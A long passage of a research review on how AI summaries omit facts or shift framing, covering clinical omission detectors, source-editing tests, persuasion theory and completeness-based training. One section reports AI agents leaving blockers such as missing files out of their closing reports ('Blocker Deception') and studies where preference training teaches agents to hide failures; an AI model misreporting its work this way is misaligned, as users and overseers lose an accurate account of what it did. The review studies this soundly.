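Lin and colleagues, citing two earlier evaluations, describe omission as the most common failure in AI-written summaries of medical records. In one, clinicians reviewed 147 summaries of patient charts and flagged 46 omissions but only 5 hallucinations (statements the record didn't support). The difference was much smaller in the other, where 47% of GPT-4's summaries of emergency department visits contained omissions and 42% contained hallucinations.

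The OmitEHR system looks for omissions without needing a doctor's summary of the same patient. It learns what matters from summaries that doctors wrote before language models were in wide use. Its developers used 5,000 hospital admissions with 2.9 million sentences of notes.

1. GPT-5-mini compares each sentence in an old record with the doctor's summary of that hospital stay. It labels the sentence as directly stated in the summary (6% of sentences), indirectly reflected (31%) or absent (64%).
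2. A much smaller model learns to predict from the notes alone which sentences the doctor's summary would reflect.
3. For a new patient, this model ranks all the sentences in the record and keeps the top 100.
4. A language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers each of the 100. OmitEHR lists the uncovered ones, most important first.

The expensive model reads only 100 sentences however long the record is, so checking one summary takes less than 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents. Lin and colleagues compared OmitEHR with a version in which GPT-5-mini judged the importance of every sentence. For 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, two doctors reviewed each system's top ten candidates without knowing which system had produced them.

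| Result of the review | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini judging importance |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that at least one doctor confirmed | 141 of 250 | 83 of 250 |
| Candidates that both doctors confirmed | 71 of 250 | 17 of 250 |
| Summaries with at least one omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

Nearly every summary therefore lacked something that both doctors considered clinically meaningful. But the study included no decoys, such as unimportant sentences or facts the summary already covered, so it can't show how often the doctors would wrongly confirm an omission. Each candidate omission also came with a short explanation written by a language model, which may have influenced the doctors.

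At least one doctor rejected 179 of OmitEHR's 250 candidates, most often because the information was unimportant and less often because the summary already contained it. On the top candidate for each summary, OmitEHR did no better than the rival method, with at least one doctor confirming 48% of its candidates and 52% of the rival's. Nobody read the full records to look for other omissions, so the number OmitEHR missed is unknown.

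The learned ranking of importance also has weaknesses. Given one sentence that the doctor's summary reflected and one that it didn't, OmitEHR ranked the reflected sentence higher 83% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-5-mini. However, GPT-5-mini had also written the labels for that test. On 300 sentences labelled by clinicians, OmitEHR scored 82% and GPT-5-mini scored 86%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

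OmitEHR also can't learn that a fact matters if doctors habitually leave it out. If doctors were uncomfortable reporting complications that the hospital had caused, and rarely mentioned them in their summaries, OmitEHR would learn to rank such complications low, and an AI summary that omitted one would pass the check. Lin and colleagues' results don't show whether this happens.

### Obstacles missing from agents' reports

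When an AI agent finishes a task, its closing message summarizes its own work. The source is a log of commands, files and errors that the user may never open. The user is in much the same position as the rater in the CUDA example, except that the agent that did the work also writes the summary.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests, these models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. It also reports that they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section headed "Blocker Deception".

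Lack of space might explain why a model drops a detail from a long trial report, but it is unlikely to explain why a model doesn't mention a missing file. "I couldn't find the sales file" takes six words and no technical knowledge, and it may change whether the user should trust the rest of the message. Inability is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI found that adding instructions to report obstacles substantially reduced these omissions in Codex, its coding agent.

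That fits Lang and colleagues' account, in which an agent learns to hide failures because reports without them look better. But it also fits an agent that has learned to write brief reports about results, with no particular tendency to hide bad news. A test could separate the two by counting how often the reports leave out equally important good news, such as finding a newer version of a file. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra can't isolate the effect of preference training either, since successive models can differ in many parts of their training.

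### Changing one fact in the source

OmitEHR uses a language model to check whether a summary contains a fact. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) instead changes the fact in the source and measures whether the existing summary becomes less likely.

Suppose a meeting transcript reports that nearly three quarters of primary schools are doing well. One summary repeats "nearly three quarters", while another has "a large share". If we edit the transcript to read "two thirds", only the second summary still matches it. A language model should therefore assign the first summary a noticeably lower probability than before, and the second about the same probability.

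COVERAGE-TRACE calculates

Δ = (1/N) [ln p(s|t) − ln p(s|t′)]

where t′ is the edited source and N is the number of tokens in the summary. A large Δ suggests that the summary depends on the fact, and a small one suggests that it omits it. The summary stays fixed, so the scoring model doesn't have to be the one that wrote it. It does have to reveal the probability it gives each token. To depend less on any one edit, the method averages Δ over up to three replacements, in this case "two thirds", "one half" and "one third". For the pair of summaries about schools, the average Δ was 0.081 higher for the one with the exact figure. In summaries of 30 tokens, a difference of that size would make the exact version about 11 times less likely relative to the vague one.

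Karkehabadi and colleagues built 80 such pairs from meeting transcripts and tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen summary that omits the fact as more suspicious than a randomly chosen summary that includes it. Guessing would give 50%.

| Change to the source | Range across the four models |
|---|---|
| Up to three replacements of the fact, averaged | 76% to 83% |
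| One replacement of the fact | 71% to 78% |
| Deleting the fact | 73% to 79% |
| Deleting an unrelated passage | 49% to 53% |
| Using a replacement meant for another example | 53% to 55% |
| One replacement, corrected for the effect of rewording | 59% to 62% |

The middle rows are encouraging because only changes to the right fact produced a useful signal. Deleting the fact worked about as well as replacing it once.

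For the last row, the researchers also reworded the fact without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect of the rewording from the effect of the replacement. This removed most of the method's advantage over guessing. Much of the original signal must therefore have come from shared words, so the method could wrongly flag a summary that covers a side effect in very different words from the report's.

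It did best on quantities, scoring 89% with one replacement and the Falcon-7B model, compared with 77% on qualifications and 72% on reasons for decisions, although each group had only 20 to 24 pairs. Qualifications are the closest of these to the caveats missing from scientific summaries. It failed on a pair in which one summary had "two years" and the other "several years". Changing the source to "four years" affected the vaguer summary slightly more, and deleting the duration didn't help.

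The pairs also make the task narrower than it sounds. Some of the altered summaries are only less precise, with "lighter alloy" in place of "titanium", while a real summary may leave out the whole subject. An automatic check found construction errors in 12 of the 80 pairs, but removing those pairs hardly changed the results. The best competing method, a small model that judges whether a summary implies a fact, scored 64%. None of the competing methods used a leading 2026 model, so asking such a model whether the fact is present might work better.

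COVERAGE-TRACE also requires someone to choose which fact to test. It can test whether a summary depends on the sentence about liver damage, but it can't identify that sentence as important. OmitEHR could supply a list of important sentences to test, though the list would lack any that OmitEHR misses.

### Unwelcome, long, late or technical?

A summary can omit a side effect because the effect is bad news, takes many words to explain, appears near the end of the report, or has a technical name. The reader loses the same information in each case, but the remedies differ. A longer summary might restore a side effect that was cut for space, but a summarizer that avoids bad news could use the extra space for something else.

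In the clinical study, Lin and colleagues found that a sentence's position in the record was barely better than chance, at 54%, at predicting whether the doctor's summary would reflect it. Its length was only slightly better, at 59%. Important sentences weren't concentrated in one place, so a summarizer that favoured the opening notes would miss many of them, whether the news was good or bad. But these figures describe the doctors' choices. The study didn't sort the AI's omissions by position, length, technicality or whether the news was bad, so it can't show why Gemini left anything out.

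COVERAGE-TRACE can't explain why summarizers omit unwelcome content either, because fixed rules created the omissions in its test pairs. The changes of tense in Peters and Chin-Yee's study show that length isn't the only cause of broader conclusions, but writing style remains a possible explanation. Adverse effects appeared consistently in the salience maps of Trienes and colleagues, which is some evidence against a general tendency to omit bad news.

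None of these studies of real summaries or agents' reports uses a before-and-after test to show that preference training caused the omissions. Lang and colleagues do show that preference training can cause an agent to hide failures, but with simulated raters and a handful of possible actions. They also cite two 2024 studies, neither about summaries, as evidence that language models learn deceptive behaviour when their raters have limited time or information.

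Editing the source, as COVERAGE-TRACE does, could distinguish between the explanations if the summarizer wrote a new summary each time. One version of a trial report could say that the drug worsened liver function in two patients, and another that it improved liver function in two patients. The sentences have the same length, position and technical vocabulary, and differ only in whether the news is good or bad. Running the same model before and after preference training would show whether training changed how it treats each version. These invented figures give the share of summaries that include the sentence.

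| Model | Liver function worsened | Liver function improved |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 60% | 60% |
| After training, if it reduces detail generally | 40% | 40% |
| After training, if it discourages bad news | 40% | 60% |

Equal rates wouldn't necessarily mean that the summarizer chose the right content, because a patient deciding whether to take the drug probably needs to know about worsening more than about an unexpected improvement. The edited pairs would measure only whether the direction of the news affects what the summarizer includes.

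A further comparison could test whether summarizers leave out the side effect because raters can't see the full report. Two groups of raters would judge the same pairs of summaries, but only one group would have the report. A separate summarizer would then be trained on each group's choices. If only the summarizer trained on choices made without the report became less likely to mention the liver damage, letting raters read the report would be an effective remedy. If both summarizers became less likely to mention it, the raters who saw the side effect in the report must also have preferred summaries without it, and giving raters the report wouldn't solve the problem.

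## Emphasis and framing in summaries whose statements are all true

Suppose ten people review a pair of headphones. Six like them, four don't, and a summary has room to quote three reviews. If it quotes three favourable ones, every quotation is accurate, but a reader who takes them as representative will conclude that all the reviewers liked the headphones, when only six did.

A fact-check would find nothing wrong with this summary. The damage appears only when distortion is measured on what the reader believes afterwards. Let b(t) be the approval rate that a reader would infer from all ten reviews and b(s) the rate inferred from the summary. The distortion is then

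d(s,t) = |b(s) − b(t)|

| Favourable quotations out of three | Reader's estimate | Distortion | Chance under random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 40 points | 17% |
| 2 | 67% | 7 points | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 27 points | 30% |
| 0 | 0% | 60 points | 3% |

Choosing the quotations at random would give the right estimate across many summaries, but each summary would still be off by an average of 20 points. Choosing two favourable reviews and one unfavourable one gets much closer. The sentence "six of ten buyers liked them" gives the exact proportion and is shorter than three quotations, so lack of space doesn't explain the misleading summary.

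The distortion also depends on how much the reader trusts the selection. A sceptic may know that the summarizer quotes favourable reviews whenever it can. That reader learns only that at least three of the ten reviews were favourable. If every number from zero to ten seemed equally likely beforehand, the sceptic would estimate that 65% of the reviews were favourable, which is nearly right. But the estimate would be the same if only three people, or all ten, had liked the headphones.

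### When the sender and the reader want different things

*Information-Theoretic Approach to Strategic Communication as a Hierarchical Game* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2015) extends rate-distortion theory to a sender and a reader with different distortion measures. In a product review, let X be the product's quality, X̂ the reader's estimate of it, and θ the amount by which the sender would like the reader to overrate it. The reader wants to minimize (X − X̂)², while the sender wants to minimize (X + θ − X̂)².

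X and θ follow bell curves across products, and only the sender sees them. The sender commits to a rule for writing messages. The reader knows the rule and makes the best possible estimate from each message. If θ were the same for every product, the reader could subtract it.

With unlimited space, the sender's best rule is to report X + αθ. When X and θ are independent, and r is the variance of θ divided by that of X,

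α = (√(1 + 4r) − 1) / 2r

If the variances are equal, α is about 0.62, so the message contains 62% of the exaggeration the sender would like the reader to accept. Exaggerating more would make the reader discount the message too heavily. Akyol and colleagues write that the sender "never flat out lies", although sending a number that mixes quality with exaggeration is less honest than giving three accurate quotations.

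The same α is best when space is limited. The table shows, for equal variances, the reader's average squared error as a share of the error with no message.

| Bits per product | Sender and reader want the same thing | Sender wants to exaggerate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.28 |

After two bits, extra space hardly helps the reader of the slanted message, because it can't remove the slant.

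*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a sender can gain even when it must report its evidence honestly. In the paper's example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the full result. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants.

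The prosecutor does better with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows these rates, so he takes an incriminating result to mean a 50% chance of guilt and convicts all 60.

The judge's beliefs are still right on average. They are 50% for 60 defendants and zero for the other 40, which averages to the original 30%. A sender can't make a reader who reasons this well too confident on average, but it can change how often the reader acts. The trusting headphone shopper doesn't reason this way and could end up too optimistic about every product.

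### What the theory leaves out about trained summarizers

A trained summarizer fits the commitment assumption quite well, because training fixes how it turns documents into summaries before it sees a particular document. Its reward can also differ from the reader's interests, as the sender's aims do.

Suppose a reference model quotes three headphone reviews chosen at random, and raters give a summary one extra point for each favourable quotation. With β at 1, the solution for KL-penalized training raises the chance of three favourable quotations from 17% to 42%. Even if nobody wants shoppers to overrate the headphones, a trusting reader's average estimate of the share of favourable reviews rises from 60% to 77%.

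However, most readers don't know the summarizer's rule. Unlike the judge, who knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, a shopper usually doesn't know how often a summarizer drops complaints, and so can't correct for it. The raters' aims are also less definite than the sender's in these models. Raters score the text, not the purchase that follows it, so the reward may push readers' beliefs in a direction that benefits nobody. The theory shows how true statements can mislead, but experiments are needed to measure the direction and size of any slant in real summaries.

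### Summaries that change investment decisions

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, measured changes in belief directly, using language models as the readers. Each reader saw either a financial document or its summary and gave probabilities for three judgments of the company: bearish, neutral or bullish. The researchers measured distortion as

d(s,t) = ½ Σ |p(v|s) − p(v|t)|, summed over the three judgments v

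In the headphones example, where only two opinions are possible, this formula gives 0.4 for the summary with three favourable quotations, which equals the 40 points calculated earlier.

The documents were 300 management-discussion sections from quarterly filings and 297 earnings call transcripts, all from large US companies in 2025. GPT-5.4-mini reduced each one to 4–5% of its length. The most likely judgment changed for 31.5% of the filings and 24.9% of the calls. When the same readers reread the originals, it changed for 7.0% and 5.7%, so random variation explains a minority of the changes.

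Some summarizers moved judgments of many companies towards bearish and others towards bullish. A preference for good news shared by all the summarizers would have moved the judgments in the same direction.

To look for a cause, Lee and colleagues sorted the facts in each document into headline results, boilerplate and context, such as comparisons, offsetting facts and caveats. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. Adding the missing context to summaries that had changed a judgment restored the original judgment in 37% of cases, while adding the same number of boilerplate or random facts restored it in 16% to 19%. Without context, the headline results had therefore influenced judgments too much, although missing context doesn't account for most of the changed judgments.

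Telling GPT-5.4-mini to keep the details needed to interpret each point, within the same number of bullet points, reduced changed judgments from 31.5% to 21.2% for filings and from 24.9% to 22.1% for calls. In another method, two models wrote summaries and an agent checked their disagreements against the source before choosing one. This reduced the rates to 19.5% for filings and 19.9% for calls.

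The readers were two small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, so human investors might react differently. The test also treats the judgment based on the full document as the standard, whether or not that judgment would have been a good investment decision.

### Product reviews that became more neutral

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) tested whether summaries keep the sentiment of their sources. GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and a summary counted as changing the framing if the two labels differed. On average, the models tested changed the framing in 26.42% of cases.

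The paper's first version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, gives detailed results for four models on 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Each summary covered a single review or interview. Three models changed the framing of 14.5% to 16% of the reviews, and Phi-3-mini changed 34.5%. The following table shows the total changes in each direction.

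| Model | Reviews made more favourable | Reviews made less favourable | Interviews made more favourable | Interviews made less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% | 14.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.6% | 7.3% | 12.0% | 10.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 10.7% | 23.8% | 16.4% | 9.8% |

The most common change in the reviews was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 6.2% to 7.4% of summaries from the first three models and 21.2% of those from Phi-3-mini. This counts against a simple tendency to please, since a summarizer biased toward a cheerful tone would be unlikely to tone down praise.

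But the totals depend on how many of the reviews were positive. If 700 of the 1,000 were positive and 150 were negative, Llama 3 8B would have made about 11% of the positive reviews less favourable and 28% of the negative ones more favourable. It would then have softened criticism at a higher rate than praise, even though more summaries moved downwards than upwards. A tendency to flatten strong opinions could also produce changes in both directions.

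A summary isn't always misleading when its sentiment label differs from the original review's. One reviewer praised a tablet's apps and light weight, complained about its storage and battery, and decided to return it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and GPT-3.5's summary of it negative. Yet the summary mentioned the apps, the main complaints and the return, so a shopper would probably have drawn much the same conclusion from either text.

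Sentiment can affect purchases. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a study in which 70 people read either original reviews or summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The often-quoted increase of 32% is an increase of 32 percentage points.

The researchers chose examples with extreme changes in framing, such as from negative to positive. In the paper's first version, only 1.4% to 2.2% of the review summaries changed that way. The experiment therefore shows that reversing a review's sentiment can change what people want to buy, but it doesn't measure the effect of a typical summary.

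### More weight on the beginning

Alessa and colleagues also split each source into three equal parts and compared each part's embedding with the summary's. They counted a summary as favouring the beginning if its cosine similarity to the first part was more than 0.05 higher than its similarity to the middle part.

In the first version, 5.4% to 7.6% of the review summaries and 4.0% to 6.1% of the interview summaries met this condition. In the final version, the average across models was 10.12%. This bias affects which content the summarizer chooses, unlike an LLM judge's preference for a summary in a particular position. It could mislead a shopper if a review opened with praise and ended with a serious fault. But many writers put their main point first, so giving the beginning extra weight isn't necessarily a mistake.

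Attempts to fix one problem often worsened another. The table shows some of the results for Llama 3 8B on the Amazon reviews.

| Method | Framing changed | Summary favoured the beginning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Summarize each third separately, then combine | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Make negative words less likely | 13.6% | 18.4% |
| Ask for unbiased coverage and unchanged sentiment | 15.2% | 22.9% |

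Summarizing each third separately made the summaries more similar to the source overall, but similarity to the beginning increased most. Making negative words less likely gave the fewest framing changes of these methods. This can help when a summary of a review is too harsh, but it could also weaken a justified complaint.

### Does a neutral news summary lose something?

Framing is harder to define in news than in product reviews. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, count a summary as framed if its emphasis, omissions or wording favour one interpretation of events. One human-written summary said that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in burgers and sausages in South Africa. A system's summary gave fewer facts and a stronger opinion, describing "a growing scandal" over meat products.

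They studied 15,499 summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems. Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed, and experts labelled 320 summaries to check the votes. The experts agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" verdicts, but also found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the models had called unframed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these figures to correct each system's rate:

estimated framing rate = 0.163 + 0.615 × (share that the models called framed)

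By this estimate, about 53% of the human-written summaries of political news were framed, and nearly all the larger models exceeded that rate. For health and science, the human rate was 31%, and many larger models exceeded it. Small models often had lower rates, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey a clear interpretation.

Length may explain some of the difference. Framed texts averaged 147 words and unframed ones 83, and a longer summary has more room for a loaded phrase. But the correlation between length and framing was only 0.19, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Another problem is that the baseline is human summaries rather than the BBC article, which might itself have presented the events as a scandal. A summary that repeated the article's view would count as framed, even if it left readers with the same impression the article did.

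In *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) examine the problem of summaries losing *moral framing*, language that presents an action as right or wrong. If an article quotes campaigners condemning a climate plan, the summary "the NGOs criticized the US plan" is accurate but leaves out how strongly they objected.

The researchers tried five prompts with a limit of 200 words. Eight experts in media and communication compared summaries by Llama 3 70B, rated from 1 to 5 how well each preserved the article's moral framing, and explained their ratings. The researchers then sorted the explanations into categories. The last two columns give the share of explanations for each prompt that mentioned lost or added framing.

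| Prompt | Expert rating | Framing lost | Framing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize the article | 2.83 | 58% | 3% |
| Preserve its moral framing | 3.46 | 35% | 14% |
| List the moral words first, then preserve them | 3.67 | 21% | 23% |
| Preserve moral words marked by people | 3.71 | 42% | 17% |
| Preserve moral words found by a trained classifier | 3.96 | 2% | 2% |

Experts' main objection to the plain summaries was that they lost the article's framing. Asking the model to preserve the framing reduced that complaint, but the model then sometimes added moral language to neutral passages. The classifier trained on human annotations did best at avoiding both problems.

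All four of the more specific prompts scored significantly higher than the plain one, but the differences among the four weren't significant, and the experts reviewed only 24 articles. The only prompts that crowd workers preferred to the plain one were those with words supplied by people or by the classifier, and the difference was less than 0.3 points. None of the automatic scores, including a count of the moral words that the summary kept, correlated significantly with the workers' ratings.

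A test based on readers' beliefs could detect both lost and added framing. One group would read the article, another would read the summary, and both would say how serious the event was and who was responsible. "A growing scandal" would count as distortion only if it changed those answers. The test wouldn't show whether the article itself was fair, because a summary that left readers with the same beliefs as a slanted article would still pass.

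### Is preference training the cause?

These studies don't compare the same summarizer before and after preference training, so they don't establish whether that training affects framing. Pastorino and Moosavi found that models fine-tuned on human-written BBC summaries had framing rates about 8 to 19 percentage points lower than their base versions. This suggests that training data can affect framing, but because the fine-tuning used example summaries rather than preferences, it doesn't show whether training on raters' choices would increase or decrease framing.

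*SUMFORU* (2025) comes closer to preference training, using reinforcement learning to train a summarizer of product reviews for shoppers with particular needs. Three annotators read the reviews for ten cases and ranked summaries from four methods by usefulness, and the reinforcement-learning version did best. But a useful summary can still mislead shoppers about the overall balance of opinion. Some imbalance may even be what the shopper needs. Someone buying headphones for phone calls may learn more from one complaint about the microphone than from five compliments on the colour.

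Another possible cause is a tendency to exaggerate the majority view. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which summaries of opinions amplified the majority's sentiment and weakened the minority's. With six favourable reviews out of ten, that tendency and a preference for good news would both produce three favourable quotations. Testing a second pair of headphones with only four favourable reviews would distinguish the two causes, because the majority would no longer be favourable.

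| Summarizer's tendency | Estimate when 6 of 10 reviews are favourable | Estimate when 4 of 10 are favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the balance as closely as it can | 67% | 33% |
| Prefers good news | 100% | 100% |
| Exaggerates the majority view | 100% | 0% |

Shuffling the reviews would prevent a bias toward the earliest ones from affecting the result. Researchers could run this test on the same model before and after preference training. If the model preserved the balance of reviews before preference training but quoted three favourable reviews of each product afterwards, preference training would be the likely cause. If it exaggerated the majority view both times, the cause would lie earlier in its training.

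## Training summarizers on measured completeness instead of overall preference

If overall preferences teach a summarizer to drop important facts, training it on a direct count of the facts it keeps might help. Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) tested this with DPO in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*. They trained the same model on pairs selected by one overall score and on pairs selected by separate scores for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. Detailed separate scores worked better, but mainly by making summaries more accurate and more concise, while completeness rose by only a few points.

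### From three scores to a preference pair

Thirteen language models summarized 14,000 documents, including news articles, medical papers, government reports and meeting transcripts. Llama 3 70B then scored about 125,000 of the summaries. For each document it had a list of *key facts*, short statements that a language model had extracted from a summary written by a person. It calculated three percentages:

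- Faithfulness is the share of the summary's sentences that are factually correct.
- Completeness is the share of the key facts that the summary contains.
- Conciseness is the share of the summary's sentences that contain a key fact.

A summary could be the preferred one in a pair if its three scores averaged at least 80%, and the rejected summary had to score at least 20 points lower. In one pair, the preferred summary had 100% faithfulness, 60% completeness and 100% conciseness, and the rejected one had 25%, 60% and 50%. Both contained the same share of the key facts, so training on this pair rewarded faithfulness and conciseness but not completeness.

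Song and colleagues used such pairs to train Llama 3 8B and released the result as SummLlama. For comparison, they trained other versions on ratings from 1 to 5. People then checked each model's summaries of 70 documents.

| Training | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 90.2% | 63.6% | 78.4% |
| One overall rating | 94.7% | 67.5% | 84.0% |
| Three ratings | 92.5% | 66.4% | 86.9% |
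| Three percentages (SummLlama) | 98.0% | 69.7% | 95.9% |

Splitting the overall rating into three made little difference. The improvement came from counting sentences and facts. With three 1-to-5 ratings, nearly every summary by a large language model got at least 4, so older and smaller systems wrote 81% of the rejected summaries. The resulting training pairs mostly taught the model to avoid writing like an old system. Replacing the ratings with percentages based on the counts reduced the older systems' share of rejected summaries to 31%.

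Training on one overall rating had already raised completeness by 3.9 points, and SummLlama added another 2.2, a small difference for a test of 70 documents.

Song and colleagues also trained a model on each score separately. The table gives automatic scores, which are lower than the human ones.

| Trained on | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 86.4% | 58.3% | 45.0% | 63.2% |
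| Faithfulness only | 94.2% | 57.7% | 68.6% | 73.5% |
| Completeness only | 84.6% | 64.0% | 43.8% | 64.1% |
| Conciseness only | 87.7% | 49.3% | 89.2% | 75.4% |
| All three (SummLlama) | 93.1% | 61.4% | 65.9% | 73.5% |

The model trained only on conciseness left out half of the key facts, yet it had the highest average because the three scores are weighted equally, so a large gain in conciseness can offset a serious loss of content. Anyone can see this from the table and change the weights, which is harder when a reward model has combined the same qualities into one number.

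Song and colleagues also trained a reward model on the SummLlama pairs and used it for reinforcement learning. The resulting summarizer did worse on all three scores than the model they started with. They blame the reward model, whose scores correlated at 0.78 with the larger model's evaluations. Reinforcement learning can fail for other reasons, so this is only weak evidence against learned rewards in general.

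### Who chose the key facts?

The list of key facts can contain nothing that the human summary left out. Suppose the person who summarized the drug-trial report mentioned the benefit and the patient's story but not the side effect. With one fact per sentence, two 20-word summaries would get these scores:

| Summary | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit, patient's story | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
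| Benefit, side effect | 100% | 50% | 50% | 67% |

These two summaries qualify as a training pair, and the one that omits the side effect is preferred. The sentence about the side effect even counts as padding in the conciseness score. OpenAI's researchers found such gaps when they inspected human-written reference summaries of news articles.

A physician who read the list could add the side effect. Both summaries would then contain two of the three key facts and score 89%, so they would no longer form a pair. The physician would also have to give the side effect more weight to train the summarizer to include it over the story.

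### Does the trade-off itself improve?

A summarizer trained on one average can't easily serve both a reader who wants detail and one who wants only the main point. Liu, Ding and Henao (2026), in *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, trained three open models to follow prompts that asked for completeness, conciseness or a balance of the two. They defined both qualities as Song and colleagues did.

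For each document, the method ranks 15 candidate summaries by score and penalizes the model for giving a worse candidate a higher probability per token than a better one. The score depends on the prompt. When the prompt asks for completeness, it is

completeness + conciseness + δ(completeness − conciseness)

With δ at 0.1, a summary with 90% completeness and 10% conciseness scores 1.08, and one with 10% completeness and 90% conciseness scores 0.92. A plain sum would score both at 1. Two further terms in the training loss improve the model's own summary and push it towards the requested balance.

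The table gives completeness first and conciseness second. For two of the prompts, Liu and colleagues excluded summaries with perfect scores from their averages. The figures here include those summaries, based on the reported share of perfect summaries, so they are approximate.

| Model | Asked for completeness | Asked for balance | Asked for conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 76%, 57% | 70%, 69% | 68%, 82% |
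| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 78%, 72% | 75%, 85% | 68%, 95% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 76%, 56% | 72%, 64% | 71%, 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after | 73%, 71% | 71%, 75% | 67%, 84% |
| Mistral 7B, before | 75%, 57% | 73%, 64% | 71%, 71% |
| Mistral 7B, after | 75%, 76% | 71%, 74% | 68%, 82% |
| SummLlama | 73%, 80% | 68%, 97% | 62%, 99% |

Llama's conciseness rose by 13 to 16 points under every prompt, and its completeness stayed level or rose. Qwen mostly traded some completeness for more conciseness. Mistral's trade-off between the two also improved, but its average faithfulness fell from 90% to 81%. SummLlama's summaries stayed at the concise end of the range regardless of the prompt's instructions.

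Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a different automatic scorer, G-Eval+, in case the models had learned to exploit the one used in training. On G-Eval+, which has a maximum rating of 5, Llama's completeness rose by 0.03 to 0.13, while its conciseness fell by 0.05 under every prompt. Qwen's completeness rose by 0.26 to 0.38 with almost no change in conciseness, and Mistral got worse on both. Llama's large gain in conciseness therefore appeared only on the training scorer. Qwen shows the strongest evidence of a real improvement on G-Eval+, although its completeness fell on the training scorer.

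People noticed the effect of the prompts. Five annotators compared summaries with the same number of sentences, and 85% of the time they picked the one whose prompt put more weight on completeness.

These trade-offs differ from the operational curves in earlier sections because conciseness here doesn't measure length. A single long sentence with one key fact and a lot of padding counts as 100% concise. To show that a summarizer keeps more in the same space, the researchers would also have to hold word count fixed.

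### Factual errors that raters miss

*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* reports that, on Reddit posts, training on human preferences lowered AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency, for all three models tested. The score fell from 84.9 to 73.1 for BART, from 89.6 to 81.5 for GPT-J and from 91.4 to 90.2 for Llama 3.2. The paper cites earlier research in which annotators often overlooked factual errors, even when instructed to consider them.

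OpenAI's labelers, by contrast, had rated summaries as more accurate after preference training. They may have missed errors that AlignScore caught, or AlignScore may score accurate summaries too low because of their wording. FactCC, another automatic measure, fell for BART and Llama but rose for GPT-J, so the evidence for a decline is only suggestive.

The paper's alternative builds preference pairs without human raters. The summarizer writes two very similar summaries of a document, so that they differ in facts more than in style. Two imperfect metrics score both summaries. One compares sentence embeddings, and the other estimates whether the source implies the summary. If the metrics disagree about which summary is better, the program discards the pair. This removed 27% to 37% of pairs.

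If two metrics each pick the more accurate summary 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 58% of pairs and be right on about 84% of those. Real metrics make some of the same mistakes, and requiring them to agree doesn't remove those.

DPO on the remaining pairs raised AlignScore for every model tested. On Reddit posts, BART, GPT-J and Llama all ended with scores between 93 and 95. Using a single metric was less reliable. A DeepSeek model's score fell from 89.1 to 85.6 with one metric alone, but rose to 90.9 with both metrics and the filter.

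The trained models also dropped details to reduce the risk of getting them wrong. A faithfulness score doesn't penalize this, because a fact that isn't in the summary can't be false. A summarizer that often misreports how frequently a side effect occurs can avoid a lower score by omitting the side effect. Adding a measure of completeness could prevent this, but combining more faithfulness metrics wouldn't.

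### Judging a summary by its use

Developers can check whether someone can still complete a task with the summary, rather than list important facts. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression* (2024) applies rate-distortion theory to shortened prompts for language models, defining distortion as the loss in the model's answer when it reads the shortened prompt. The *distortion-rate function* D*(R) is the lowest average distortion possible at rate R. It describes the same trade-off as R(D) with the axes swapped.

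We can calculate the curve by setting a penalty for length and choosing the version of each prompt with the lowest sum of distortion and penalty. Different penalties give different points on the curve. Suppose a model has to answer one yes-or-no question about each of two reports.

| Words kept | Errors on report A | Errors on report B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% |

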